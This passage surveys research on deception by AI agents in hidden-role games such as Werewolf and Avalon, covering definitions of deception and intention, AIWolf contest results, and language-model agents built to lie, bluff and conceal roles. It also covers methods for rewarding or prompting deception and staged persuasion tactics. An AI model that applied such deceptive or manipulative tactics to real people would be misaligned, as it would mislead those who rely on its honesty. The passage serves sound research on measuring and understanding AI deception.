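Concealment is harder to classify because it may leave others unsure without making them wrong. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as "negative deception". Mahon replies that keeping people ignorant is different from making them mistaken. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) calls both deception. "Targeted" deception makes an observer settle on a particular false goal, while "equivocal" deception, which in a hidden-role game would be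 concealment, makes the real goal and a false one seem equally likely.

### Intention as a test

Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), defined belief and intention by how an agent would act if circumstances were different. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarize the definitions:

- An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed it to be false.
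- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to choose differently.
- One agent deceives another about something if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about it, and the deceiver does not share that belief.

They illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and a target then decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller scores 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

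In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller scores 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating, because the target then attacks. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and score 3, so it defends to prevent the attack. This counts as deception because the target treats the weak signaller as strong.

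Yet the target learns nothing from the signal, because both types defend. It thinks the signaller is strong with probability 90% both before and after. The definition therefore also covers concealment in which the target acts on a false assumption. Oddly, it also implies that the signaller has no belief about its own strength, since it would defend whichever type it was. By the same definition, a werewolf that imitated villagers perfectly would not believe that it was a werewolf.

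### Applying the test

Sahbane and colleagues attribute intention only to systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A werewolf that claims to be the seer because of a fixed rule does not meet this criterion. It would make the same claim even if the village already trusted it completely, and only the programmer would change the rule.

Suppose the loyal players in The Resistance are certain to choose a tree-search spy for later missions whatever it does. A success card then gives the Resistance a point and gains the spy nothing. Whitehouse's split spy, which also simulates worlds where it is loyal, should switch to a fail card. When it plays success in the ordinary game, it does so to gain trust. The spy with the special bluffing rule might keep playing success, because that rule favours the card it would usually play in its other possible roles. The case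 that it intends to deceive is therefore weaker. There is no such case for the naive spy, because its simulated opponents always face a spy.

The case for intention is clearest in DeepRole's design. Its value networks reflect earlier votes only through the score and the public belief. When the other players will reject a team however DeepRole votes, its vote cannot change the score or the next proposer, so it can affect the estimated value of the game only through the public belief. If DeepRole still prefers one vote to the other, it must be because of the vote's effect on that belief, whether DeepRole is a spy or Merlin.

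In one game, DeepRole, playing as Merlin, rejected safe teams and exasperated a human teammate. The risk that the Assassin would identify Merlin helps explain this, since Merlin would otherwise have little reason to reject safe teams. DeepRole gained nothing from the teammate's confusion, so it misled the teammate unintentionally. It is unclear whether DeepRole deceived the Assassin, whose wrong guess may have been chance.

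The deception bonus for the red player in Rescue the General relied on a separate network that estimated what the other players believed. Aitchison and colleagues used this network only during training. After training, red follows a policy shaped by those estimates. It meets the test for deception only if further training counts as adapting its policy.

| Agent | States falsehoods | Represents others' beliefs | Chooses acts for their effect on those beliefs | Told or rewarded to deceive |
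|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIWolf werewolf with a rule to claim seer | Yes | No | No, the programmer did | Yes, by the rule |
| Naive tree-search spy | No | No | No | No |
| Split tree-search spy | No | Yes | Yes, through simulated replies | No |
| Tree-search spy with bluffing rule | No | Yes | Partly | Partly, by the rule |
| DeepRole as spy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepRole as Merlin | No | Yes | Yes | No |
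| Rescue the General red player with bonus | No | Explicitly only in training | In training | Yes, by the bonus |

No agent in the table could both lie and model other players. The werewolf could lie but had no model of its listeners, and the agents that modelled others had no language to lie in. Eger and Martens's One Night Ultimate Werewolf agents, which are not in the table, could do both.

### Bluffing or randomizing

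A spy who plays fail 80% of the time and success 20% may seem to be randomizing rather than deceiving. Poker programs mix their bets similarly. At equilibrium, opponents know the proportions, so they may be uncertain without being misinformed.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Take the earlier example of a mission by players 1 and 2, in which player 3 starts with a 50% suspicion of player 1 and knows how often spies play fail. If player 1 really is a spy, player 3's suspicion changes as follows:

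| Fail cards | How often this happens | Player 3's suspicion of player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 24% |
| One | 64% | 55% |
| Two | 21% | 100% |

The average suspicion afterwards is 60%, so the spy's strategy brings player 3 closer to the truth overall. Only the occasional success card misleads player 3.

But one can argue that the success card works only because player 3 doesn't know the roles. If player 3 knew them, the card would give away a point. Park and colleagues likewise count a bluff by the poker program Pluribus as deception, because its large bet on a weak hand scared the other players into folding.

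This reply is too broad. Randomizing in rock-paper-scissors also works only because the opponent is uncertain, but nobody would call it deception. Unlike a throw of rock, a mission card or a bet is evidence about something already fixed, such as a role or a hand, and a bluff makes the wrong answer look more likely. An individual success card can therefore deceive player 3, even though the strategy as a whole reveals more than it hides.

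*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which models deceivers and victims who reason at different depths, helps separate ignorance from error. It measures a victim's regret as how much worse the victim's decision was than that of a player who reasons deeply enough to infer the deception. Regret is usually measured against a player who has full information.

In the war game, the two comparisons give different results. A target that never attacks a defending signaller is right 90% of the time, so it scores an average of 0.1 points less than a player who knows the signaller's type. A player who understood the signaller's strategy but not its type would make the same choice as the target, so the target's regret is zero by the paper's measure. The target reasons correctly, and the signaller gains only because the target doesn't know its type.

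People may, for example, mistakenly expect spies to play fail every time and so trust everyone on a successful mission. The success of DeepRole and the tree-search spies may therefore have depended on opponents' mistakes as well as their ignorance of the hidden roles.

### What a win rate can show

A win rate does not show whether voters were guessing or were confident and wrong. Suppose a village has two suspects left and votes out the wrong one half the time. The voters may be guessing in every game, or they may be confident in every game but right in only half of them.

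A controlled comparison, such as the one Eger and Martens made between planned and random statements, can show that a way of speaking helps an agent win. Showing that it works by misleading the other players also requires measuring what those players believe.

Whitehouse measured the beliefs of the loyal programs that faced the bluffing spies. Aitchison and colleagues measured blue's beliefs in Rescue the General, but the result is less conclusive than its averages suggest. The averages are 0.617 with the bonus and 0.707 without it, with 95% margins of error of 0.08 and 0.07, so the two ranges overlap.

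The estimate based only on the number of players in each role, 0.659, is also within the margin of error, but it is hard to reproduce. Aitchison and colleagues report geometric averages, and a blue player who knows its own role and judges the other five only by the number of players in each role has a geometric average of about 0.45. If 0.45 is the right comparison, blue still learned something from watching, and the bonus did more to hide red than to mislead blue.

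Aitchison and colleagues also suggest why the green player learned to deceive without a bonus. They suspect that red had begun to imitate green. Blue then became hostile to green players, so green had to look like something else to survive.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that a measure called belief misalignment matched human judgments of deception better than four earlier measures. Studies of the early agents rarely measured what people believed, although Eger and Martens did in their follow-up with human players.

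Serrino and colleagues recorded how well DeepRole identified human spies, but not how well humans identified DeepRole's role. They could have tested whether it deceived the human players by asking them, before and after each vote, which role they thought it had.

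## The same contest before and after language models

The AIWolf organisers also hold contests in which agents write ordinary Japanese or English sentences instead of protocol messages. They were already doing so in 2018. The main game is still five-player Werewolf, but by 2023 most agents used large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can reply fluently to almost anything.

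### Templates and keywords in 2019

*Overview of AIWolfDial 2019 Shared Task* (Kano, Aranha and colleagues, 2019) describes one contest from before that change, hosted by the AIWolfDial workshop. Five teams entered, and three of their programs, CanisLupus, Kanolab and Udon, first converted what they read into something close to protocol messages. If a sentence contained "divined", a player's name and "werewolf", CanisLupus took it as a seer's report that the player was a werewolf, so a denial using the same words would also have counted as a report. To speak, CanisLupus picked a prepared sentence at random and filled in a name.

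The agents lied according to rules. An agent called Dreaming could pose as the seer when it was the werewolf or the possessed, if no more than one player had already claimed the role. Another, forestsan, always revealed itself on the second day if it was the possessed, because only three players are left by then and a werewolf and a possessed who recognise each other hold two of the three votes.

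*Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop of AI Werewolf and Dialog System* (2019) includes a sample game among five copies of Kanolab. Agent 1, the possessed, claims to be the seer and reports that agent 2 is a werewolf. Agent 4, the werewolf, says it would like some macarons. Agent 5, the real seer, reports that agent 3 is human. Agent 2 then says it will vote for agent 4. It explains that it is a villager, so agent 1, which accused it, must be the possessed and agent 5 must be the real seer, which leaves agent 4 as the werewolf.

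The original ten protocol messages could not express this argument, but Kanolab's developers, Issei Tsunoda and Yoshinobu Kano, had prepared it in advance. They assumed that two players who claim to be the seer are always the seer and the possessed, listed 20 possible combinations of roles and reports, and wrote reasons for them. If the situation fitted several combinations, the agent picked one at random. During the contest it often misread other agents' sentences, which could ruin its inferences, and it tended to repeat itself.

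Programs were generally poor at reading. In the same proceedings, Yu Sugawara tried to sort sentences from the 2018 contest into ten kinds, such as a request to vote for someone. A program that learned from 212 labelled sentences was right 15.8% of the time. Adding 1,653 unlabelled sentences raised its accuracy to 57.4%.

Human judges scored each agent from 1 to 5 on five criteria: natural expression, natural fit with the conversation, freedom from contradiction, agreement between actions and words, and a varied but consistent character. Udon had the highest average in Japanese, 4.00, followed by CanisLupus (3.52), Kanolab (3.40), Dreaming (2.72) and forestsan (2.68). The organisers also ran games in English, where the Japanese agents played through machine translation. Udon's score fell to 3.06 and Kanolab's to 2.00, but CanisLupus's rose to 3.93.

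### What the newer agents kept

In 2023, six Japanese-speaking agents from five teams and three English-speaking agents took part. Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *AIWolfDial 2023*, report that most of them used ChatGPT or the models behind it. The next two contests are the subject of Kano, Sahashi and colleagues (2024), in *AIWolfDial 2024*, and Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *AIWolfDial 2025*. Many entrants combined a language model with older methods, and a few did without one:

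| Agent | Language model | Older component |
|---|---|---|
| am (2023) | None | A rule-based agent from 2018, with extra sentence patterns |
| k2b ara (2023) | GPT-3 and GPT-4 | A separate role estimator, trained on about 500 games |
| sUper IL (2023) | GPT-4 | A scripted first sentence each day and random votes |
| satozaki (2024) | GPT-4o and a smaller version | Rules that decide what to say |
| Mille (2024) | A small model on the team's own computer | Scripted seer claims |
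| GPTaku (2025) | ChatGPT | Rules for each role's strategy |
| Mille (2025) | None | A protocol agent from 2017 |

Some teams added rules because the models were too cautious. One 2023 agent tended to say it needed more information, so its developers instructed it to voice suspicions even when unsure. They also had ordinary code select the instructions for each situation, because they found language models handled long lists of conditions badly.

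Getting the models to lie was harder. The kanolab team worried that GPT-4 would reveal its role, especially as the werewolf or the possessed, so they told a werewolf that it was a villager and a possessed that it was the seer, while still asking both to help the werewolves win. This kept the agent in character, but it also meant that the model didn't have to keep track of both its real role and a false one. MIV's developers took the opposite approach and described their possessed as a compulsive liar. In their experience, language models are "either too obvious or do not achieve deception at all".

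In 2024, GPTaku gave each agent other than the seer nine options: it could make no claim, or it could falsely claim to be the seer and report either result about any of the four other players. ChatGPT wrote a message for each option, compared the messages and sent the one it judged best. Eger and Martens's agents had also searched for the best statement, but they did so by calculating how each one would change the listeners' beliefs.

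### A werewolf that confessed and won

Kano and colleagues annotated one Japanese game from 2023. Two agents claimed to be the seer on the first day: sUper IL, the real seer, and k2b ara, the possessed. k2b ara soon contradicted its own claim. It mentioned the two claimants as if it were neither of them, then described agents 3 and 4 as seers although neither had claimed the role.

Both claimants were gone by the second day, which left the werewolf alone with two villagers. The rule-based agent am, playing the werewolf, announced its role. Kano and colleagues read this as a proposal to join forces with the possessed, the same tactic forestsan had used in 2019, but the possessed was already gone, so the announcement only exposed the werewolf. One villager, kanolab, sensibly replied that everyone should vote for the werewolf. The other, ChatWolf, wrote a series of vague thanks and apologies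 and voted with the werewolf, and the werewolf won.

The organisers did not use win rates in 2023, partly because an agent could win without meaningful conversation, as this one did. They also had too few games to cover the many combinations of agents and roles.

Judges' scores also have problems. The highest-rated Japanese agent of 2023, sUper IL, averaged 4.01 although it chose its votes and inspections at random. It received the second-highest score, 3.55, for agreement between its actions and its words. The agent am scored highest on this measure, with 3.80, possibly because its hand-written rules kept its votes in line with its claims. Its language was less impressive, and it came last for variety and character.

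### How far the ratings moved

Kano and colleagues concluded in 2023 that performance had "largely improved over the previous year" because of language models. The 2024 report repeats that sentence and the 2023 report's doubts about whether the agents could infer roles logically or lie, so those doubts are weak evidence about the 2024 agents.

The scores of the Japanese-speaking agents show no large improvement since 2019. These are unweighted averages of the published scores:

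| Criterion | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural expression | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Natural fit with the conversation | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Freedom from contradiction | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Actions agree with words | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Varied, consistent character | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| All criteria | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Highest-rated agent | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Expression was the only score that improved a lot and stayed higher. Kanolab, which entered all three contests, followed a similar pattern. Its expression score rose from 3.2 with its prepared reasons to 3.6 and then 4.3 with GPT-4, while its score for matching actions to words stayed between 3.5 and 3.7.

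The judges may have become stricter. Someone used to ChatGPT might give a 3 to a sentence that would have earned a 4 in 2019. The panels were small, and nobody had the same judges score old and new agents side by side. Most of the teams also changed, and those that stayed used different models.

The rules changed too. Before 2023, agents had five seconds to respond. The organisers raised the limit to five minutes in 2023 to accommodate language models, then cut it to one minute in 2024. They also reduced talk from ten turns a day in 2023 to at most five messages per agent in 2024, and an agent that speaks less has fewer chances to contradict itself. The averages therefore cannot show how much of any change came from the language models.

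The average score of English-speaking agents rose from 2.8 in 2023 to 3.4 in 2024, and the best score rose from 3.2 to 4.4. But only three agents took part in English in 2023, and most of the 2024 teams had designed their agents for Japanese and relied on the model to switch languages.

### Who won the games

The village's win rate roughly measures how well players detected lies compared with how well they told them. A village that votes at random wins about 47% of five-player games. In the Association for Computational Linguistics volume, Dolça Tellols analysed 60 Japanese games from 2019. The later figures below are sums of the published results by role.

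| Contest | Games | Village wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, Japanese | 60 | 62% |
| 2024, Japanese | 64 | 45% |
| 2024, English | 58 | 50% |
| 2025, English | 120 | 59% |

In 2019 the village caught the werewolf on the first day in 20 of the 60 games, or 33%, compared with the 20% expected from random votes. The agents were poor at understanding messages, but evidently either the werewolves' side revealed something or the village understood the seer's reports. Talking more did not help, as Tellols found that winners and losers both sent about nine messages a day.

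In 2024 the village did no better than random voting. Language models may have lied more convincingly than templates, or they may have been worse at using what the seer told them. The contests did not measure players' beliefs, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The drop could also be luck, because the combined 2024 result is only about 1.8 standard errors below that of 2019. By 2025 the village was winning nearly as often as before.

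Individual win rates are less certain still. In the Japanese games of 2024, each agent played 40 times, which gives a standard error of about eight percentage points. The judges' favourite, kanolab, won 47.5% of its games. sUper IL had the highest win rate, 62.5%, and won seven of its eight games as the werewolf. Its developers had designed it to persuade in stages when playing that role, first with logic and facts, then by building trust and finally by appealing to emotion. Eight games are too few to tell whether the method worked.

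### Five and thirteen players in 2025

The 2025 contest was in English only, and eight agents played the five-player game. Judges ranked the players in each game instead of scoring them, so the results cannot be added to the earlier table. The organisers also had GPT-4o and GPT-5 rank the agents and found that the models' rankings correlated well with the human ones, although the order sometimes differed.

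Mille made this contest the closest thing to a direct comparison with an older agent. Its developer, Katsuki Ohto, took a program he had written for the 2017 protocol contest and made it translate protocol messages into English and back. Human judges ranked it last of the eight on all five criteria. Yet it won 44% of its 77 games, about the same share as two of the agents that used language models. Character-Lab, which used GPT-5 mini, won 35%, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

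Mille's 2017 strategy could probably do better than its result suggests. The program interpreted sentences by comparing them with typical protocol statements, and it mistook many for role claims or seer reports. Misreading had also hampered the 2019 agents.

CanisLupus had the highest win rate, 67%. It shared its name with the keyword-matching agent of 2019 but ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It updated a private memo of its inferences and plans every turn to keep its play consistent. The judges preferred sunamelli, which was built on GPT-4.1 and had a 60% win rate.

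Six teams also entered a new 13-player game with three werewolves, who could confer secretly at night. The organisers had to enter several copies of some agents to make up 13 players. Kano and colleagues found the conversation less fluent and less attentive than they had expected from recent models. Agents left questions unanswered, ignored role claims, repeated themselves and complained about the silence before anyone could speak. Several would agree, one after another, with whatever one player had said. The werewolves' secret messages showed little of the teamwork the organisers had hoped for.

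The werewolves' side still won nine of the 13 games. This is weak evidence of how well they deceived, because three werewolves among 13 players would win about 79% of games if everyone voted at random and nobody used special powers. Luck also made a large difference to individual agents' results. One copy of Mille won two of its games, while an identical copy won six.

Under the 2025 AIWolfDial rules, matches may include human players, but the published results cover only games between programs, and Kano and colleagues still list mixed games as future work. Language-model agents sometimes took minutes to reply, which would make a game with people slow.

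### The protocol division and the 2026 contest

The older protocol division still exists, according to AIWolfDial's 2025 guide for developers, with nearly the same specifications apart from the language and the need to play over a network. The guide gives no dates or results, so it does not show whether a protocol contest took place that year.

AIWolfDial's 2026 call for entries covers only natural-language games in English. It replaces the 13-player village with a nine-player one that includes two werewolves. It also adds a five-player track in which agents can speak at any time, up to four times a day. In earlier contests the server decided whose turn it was, so an agent never had to choose when to claim a role or interrupt an accusation. The organisers scheduled two rounds of online matches, in July and August, and a workshop in Utrecht between 17 and 21 October 2026.

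## Language-model players measured against the older methods

In the 2025 AIWolfDial contest, Mille used a 2017 strategy against language models. Such direct matches are rare. In 2023, researchers had one language model play Avalon with a group of rule-based bots. Most later work combines the approaches, using search, CFR or explicit beliefs to help decide what a player does and a language model to handle the conversation.

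### GPT-3.5 at a table of bots

*AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used the five-player game with Merlin and the Assassin. Its loyal bot lists all possible role assignments, eliminates those that contradict the mission results, and supports the teams most likely to contain no spy. It ignores votes and discussion. The Assassin bot sabotages every mission it joins and guesses at random who Merlin is.

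The researchers then replaced either the Assassin or an ordinary Resistance member with a language model. GPT-3.5 needed only a description of the rules and its role, whereas DeepRole had to be trained for this game. The bots played 1,000 games among themselves, and GPT-3.5 played 30 in each setting.

| Player | Wins as Resistance member | Wins as Assassin | Assassin's wins by failed missions | Assassin's wins by naming Merlin |
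|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.7% | 19.1% |
| GPT-3.5 without discussion | 11.1% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with discussion | 22.2% | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% |

GPT-3.5 was probably worse than the bot as a Resistance member, since its 22.2% win rate is about two standard errors below the bot's 38.2%. The 22.2% figure is odd, because six wins in 30 games would be 20.0% and seven would be 23.3%. As the Assassin, GPT-3.5 led the bot by only half a standard error.

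Its wins as the Assassin are also poor evidence of deception. In games with discussion, it never won by failing three missions. The conversation didn't affect the bots' moves, so the Assassin's own proposals, votes and cards were probably the reason. All its wins came from naming Merlin, which it did correctly two times in three. The researchers had given each bot a separate language model that spoke for it but didn't influence its moves, and Light and colleagues suspect that these models revealed the roles.

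In another test, GPT-3.5 played every role for 60 games, and the spies won 83.3% of them even though they often exposed themselves. One Assassin recommended a teammate for "loyalty and dedication to the cause of Evil", although that player was on the loyal side. The researchers say they told the spies to keep their identity secret, but the published role prompt also included the instruction "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game". A spy following that instruction cannot claim to be loyal, which may explain some of the exposures.

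These results are for GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model, which did worse, and they don't show how later models would play. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with four copies playing the loyal side against two playing spies. The loyal side won 70% of 20 games, though this was a six-player version without Merlin.

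### Planning the move before writing the message

Meta's Cicero (2022) had already separated planning from talk in Diplomacy, a board game whose players negotiate before they move. One module planned Cicero's moves, and another wrote messages to suit them. Cicero reached human-level play, but it could plan with Diplomacy's finite list of moves, whereas most of what a Werewolf player does by day is talk. A werewolf can invent a reason for an accusation, answer a question or appeal to a friendship, none of which the first AIWolf protocol allowed.

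*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar division to Avalon. A language model writes a short Python function that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. Monte Carlo tree search uses the function to choose moves, much as DeepRole's search used its value networks.

To improve the function, the program plays its best versions against one another and selects the positions where the function's estimate differed most from the search's. The language model is given descriptions of these positions and suggests changes. The program chooses which suggestion to try next with the formula that tree search uses to choose moves, replacing a move's average result with a suggestion's average improvement. For conversation, the model writes and revises a worksheet of questions, such as whom the player suspects, which the agent answers before it speaks.

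In each of 30 six-player games, one person played with five Strategist agents. Light and colleagues describe the agents' win rate as comparable to people's in one part of the paper and higher in another. With 30 games, the standard error of the human win rate is about nine percentage points, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large difference. The person was also a newcomer among five copies of the same program, as in most of DeepRole's games with people.

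The Strategist paper found that its agent varied its actions more than people did, which made the agent's role harder to infer. Random play hides a spy only if loyal players vary their actions in a similar way, so variation alone does not measure concealment.

### Running CFR on conversation

CFR, the method behind DeepRole, needs a finite set of actions. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, created one by sorting statements into groups. Their game has seven players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor who can protect one player each night, and three villagers. The method, called latent space policy optimization, repeats four steps:

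1. A small Llama 3 model plays every role against itself. Before speaking, it writes several strategically different statements and uses one at random.
2. Another model converts each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm sorts the statements made in each role into groups with similar numbers.
3. CFR solves a simplified game in which players choose a group instead of a sentence. Votes and night actions stay the same, and neural networks estimate the regrets.
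4. Further training makes the Llama model more likely to write statements from the groups that CFR favours. The retrained model then plays again and produces new statements to sort.

After the first round, the werewolves' statements formed three groups: posing as villagers, posing as the seer or the doctor, and admitting by mistake to being werewolves. The admissions later disappeared, and new groups emerged in which werewolves invented seer results or defended each other and shifted suspicion elsewhere. The groups work like AIWolf's protocol messages, except that the program finds them itself and can add more.

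Serrino and colleagues had avoided such grouping in DeepRole because very different actions in Avalon can look alike. The same problem arises in conversation, where "player 3 is a werewolf" and "player 4 is a werewolf" are similar sentences about different players. The clustering does not check whether the statements in a group affect the game in the same way.

Xu and colleagues describe the resulting strategies as near-optimal, but CFR's proof covers two-player games, and this game has seven players. Even a perfect solution to the simplified game might be a poor strategy in the full one. The experiments compare win rates, which do not show how much an opponent trained to exploit the agent could gain.

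The paper also states that training prefers statements with lower regret. Under its formula, a statement with high regret would have done better than the current strategy, so this rule would train the model in the wrong direction. This may be an error in the text, since the agent's win rate rose with each round. Against the final version, the agents from the three rounds won 54%, 63% and 73% of games as werewolves, and 18%, 23% and 27% as the village.

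For a wider comparison, the final version played 100 games on each side against each of four other agents and a copy of itself. All of them used language models:

| Agent | How it decides what to say | Wins as werewolves | Wins as village |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Reasons in a single prompt | 58 ± 15% | 16 ± 6% |
| ReCon | Considers its own view, then its opponents' | 60 ± 12% | 16 ± 8% |
| Cicero-like agent | Learns to choose among 13 fixed intentions | 66 ± 6% | 21 ± 4% |
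| Strategic Language Agent | Learns to choose among statements the model suggests | 69 ± 12% | 25 ± 8% |
| Latent-space agent | Uses CFR on groups of statements, then retrains the model | 73 ± 11% | 27 ± 11% |

If the games are independent, the latent-space agent leads ReAct and ReCon by about two standard errors, whichever side it plays. Its leads over the other two agents could easily be due to chance. The Cicero-like agent, which has a short list of intentions such as claiming to be the seer, is the most similar to an AIWolf program. The experiment does not clearly show that an open-ended set of statements works better than such a list.

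The choice of opponent also gave the latent-space agent an advantage, because it had trained against copies of itself and the others had not. A version without the retraining step won 63% of games as the werewolves and 25% as the village, while an agent that had completed one round won 70% and 30%. Those differences are too small to show that retraining helped.

### Keeping beliefs outside the language model

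Language models can follow a conversation and still lose track of what the rules imply. Rahimirad and colleagues give a puzzle with five players, two of them spies. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain a spy, so Eve is loyal. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters got this wrong, although larger models solved it. DeepRole's belief formula would rule Eve out as a spy at once.

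Their own agent, GRAIL, keeps its beliefs in a separate program. It plays six-player Avalon without special roles, always as one of the four loyal players. A neural network first estimates how likely each player is to be a spy, based on the teams, votes and mission results so far. The network was trained on more than 100,000 human games, mostly from ProAvalon.com, the site where DeepRole had played, although 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough. DeepRole's calculations assume that other players use the strategy it has just computed, whereas GRAIL's network learned how people play.

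The language model reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. The program turns this answer into a small shift in probability, because language models often handle numbers badly. A factor graph, which links unknown quantities to the evidence and rules that constrain them, then combines the estimates with the rule that there are exactly two spies. GRAIL generally approves a team only if each member is more likely to be loyal than not. The language model also writes messages based on these probabilities.

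GRAIL's final numbers are not ordinary probabilities. For each player, it compares the most likely pair of spies that includes the player with the most likely pair that does not. An invented example shows the effect:

| Player | Network's estimate that the player is a spy | GRAIL's belief | Probability counting all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 84% | 77% |
| B | 60% | 78% | 67% |
| C | 30% | 22% | 25% |
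| D | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| E | 20% | 14% | 15% |

GRAIL gives the most likely pair, A and B, too much influence because it ignores the many less likely pairs. Its vote would be the same here with either set of numbers, but its messages might sound too sure. The researchers calibrated the network's estimates, but ignoring the less likely pairs afterward can undo some of that work. Since a loyal player has only ten pairs to consider, a program could include them all.

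In games between programs, teams of four GRAIL agents won 75% of 80 games against various spies, and teams of full-size DeepSeek-R1 agents won 71%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GRAIL's advantage was that it generated less than a tenth as much text. The graph also made it less dependent on a strong language model. It still won 75% of its games when it used an 8-billion-parameter model and formed its beliefs without the chat.

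Without the graph, a prompted agent built on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model won less often than one built on the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's loyal players tended to agree when a spy made simple requests such as "I should be in the party".

### GRAIL against people

In the human study, two people played the spies, and one person joined three agents on the loyal side. The participants did not know that any players were programs. The loyal side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The gap is large, but with so few games it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

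Rahimirad and colleagues call GRAIL the first language agent to defeat people in a controlled study. The people were novices, and the study had no games with four loyal humans for comparison, so the win rate does not show whether GRAIL was a better teammate than a person. Other measures give more direct evidence that it was. GRAIL's votes separated safe teams from unsafe ones better than its human teammates' votes did, and participants rated its suggestions as more helpful.

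GRAIL's estimates were less certain for human spies than for programs playing the spies. The researchers take this as evidence that people deceive better, but it shows only that people were harder to read. Novices may also play less predictably, which would make their actions less informative even if they were not trying to mislead anyone.

The experiments did not include DeepRole, and the two programs could not have played each other without changes. DeepRole plays five-player games that include Merlin, and it plays silently. GRAIL plays neither spies nor Merlin, so it has never had to hide its role. The researchers expect that an agent in those roles would also need to reason about what other players believe about it.

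### Beliefs that the agents rarely followed

A language model may not act on the beliefs it receives. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine-player Werewolf with a DeepSeek chat model. Three players were werewolves, and the village included a witch, who can save a victim of the werewolves or poison a player.

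A separate program updated each agent's beliefs about the others' roles by the rule

logit(new belief) = logit(old belief) + w × d × c,

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), w is the weight of this kind of event, d is the direction in which it points, and c is how far the agent trusts its source. Suppose an agent gives player 5 a one-in-three chance of being a werewolf, and a player who claims to be the seer then accuses player 5. If w × d is 1 and the agent fully trusts the claim, its suspicion rises to 58%. If c is only 0.2, it rises to 38%.

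In Bayes' rule, the added term would depend on how much more often werewolves attract such an accusation than villagers do. DeepRole calculates the corresponding probabilities from its strategy. Gao and colleagues chose their numbers by hand, so a stated belief of 60% may not be right 60% of the time.

| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Village wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% |
| Village only | 150 | 25.3% |
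| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% |
| Everyone, with more games running at once | 100 | 30.0% |

The rise in the village's win rate from 20.5% to 39.0% is unlikely to be luck. The researchers ran games from the same 200 starting conditions with and without the beliefs. In 58 cases the village won only with the beliefs, and in 21 it won only without them. Yet when everyone saw the beliefs, an agent's action matched the program's top suggestion only about 21% of the time.

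Gao and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They point out that the village gained more when only the werewolves saw the beliefs than when only the village did, but that six-point gap is just 1.2 standard errors. The evidence is stronger that showing beliefs to the werewolves alone helped the village, at about 2.3 standard errors above the games without beliefs. A list of suspected werewolves is of little use to werewolves and may have distracted them. The researchers propose a test with shuffled beliefs to separate the effect of the beliefs' content from that of a longer prompt.

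The beliefs gave the village only weak evidence about who the werewolves were. When only the village saw them, the top suspect was a werewolf in 49% of decisions, compared with 37.5% for a random guess among the eight other players. Stronger instructions to follow the beliefs raised the share of matching actions only from 25% to 28%. The village's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

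The witch's choices changed more visibly. Without beliefs, witches used the poison in 29 of 200 games and killed a member of their own side 22 times. With beliefs, they used it in 11 games and made that mistake four times. They poisoned seven werewolves in each set, so the beliefs seem to have made them more cautious without helping them catch more werewolves.

This experiment now records a belief alongside each decision, but that record does not explain the decision. By contrast, anyone can recalculate DeepRole's vote from its beliefs and estimated values. When a werewolf in this experiment votes against the suggestion, it may have made a mistake, responded sensibly to the conversation or betrayed a fellow werewolf to look innocent. Gao and colleagues describe these possibilities but have not yet determined which one applies to each recorded decision.

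### Studying the words themselves

Researchers can use transcripts to study deceptive wording separately from votes and night actions. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) uses a language model to read Mafia transcripts and guess who the mafia are. The paper compares the model's accuracy on games between people with its accuracy on games between language models, taking lower accuracy to mean that the mafia hid better.

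Unlike a win rate, this measure does not depend on how the village votes, and it lets researchers compare people and models without putting them in the same game. Earlier mixed games had players speak in turn, which Kao and colleagues think may favour language models. But a low score from the detector does not establish that the other players believed the lies, because it may detect the signs of lying in human writing and miss different signs in a model's.

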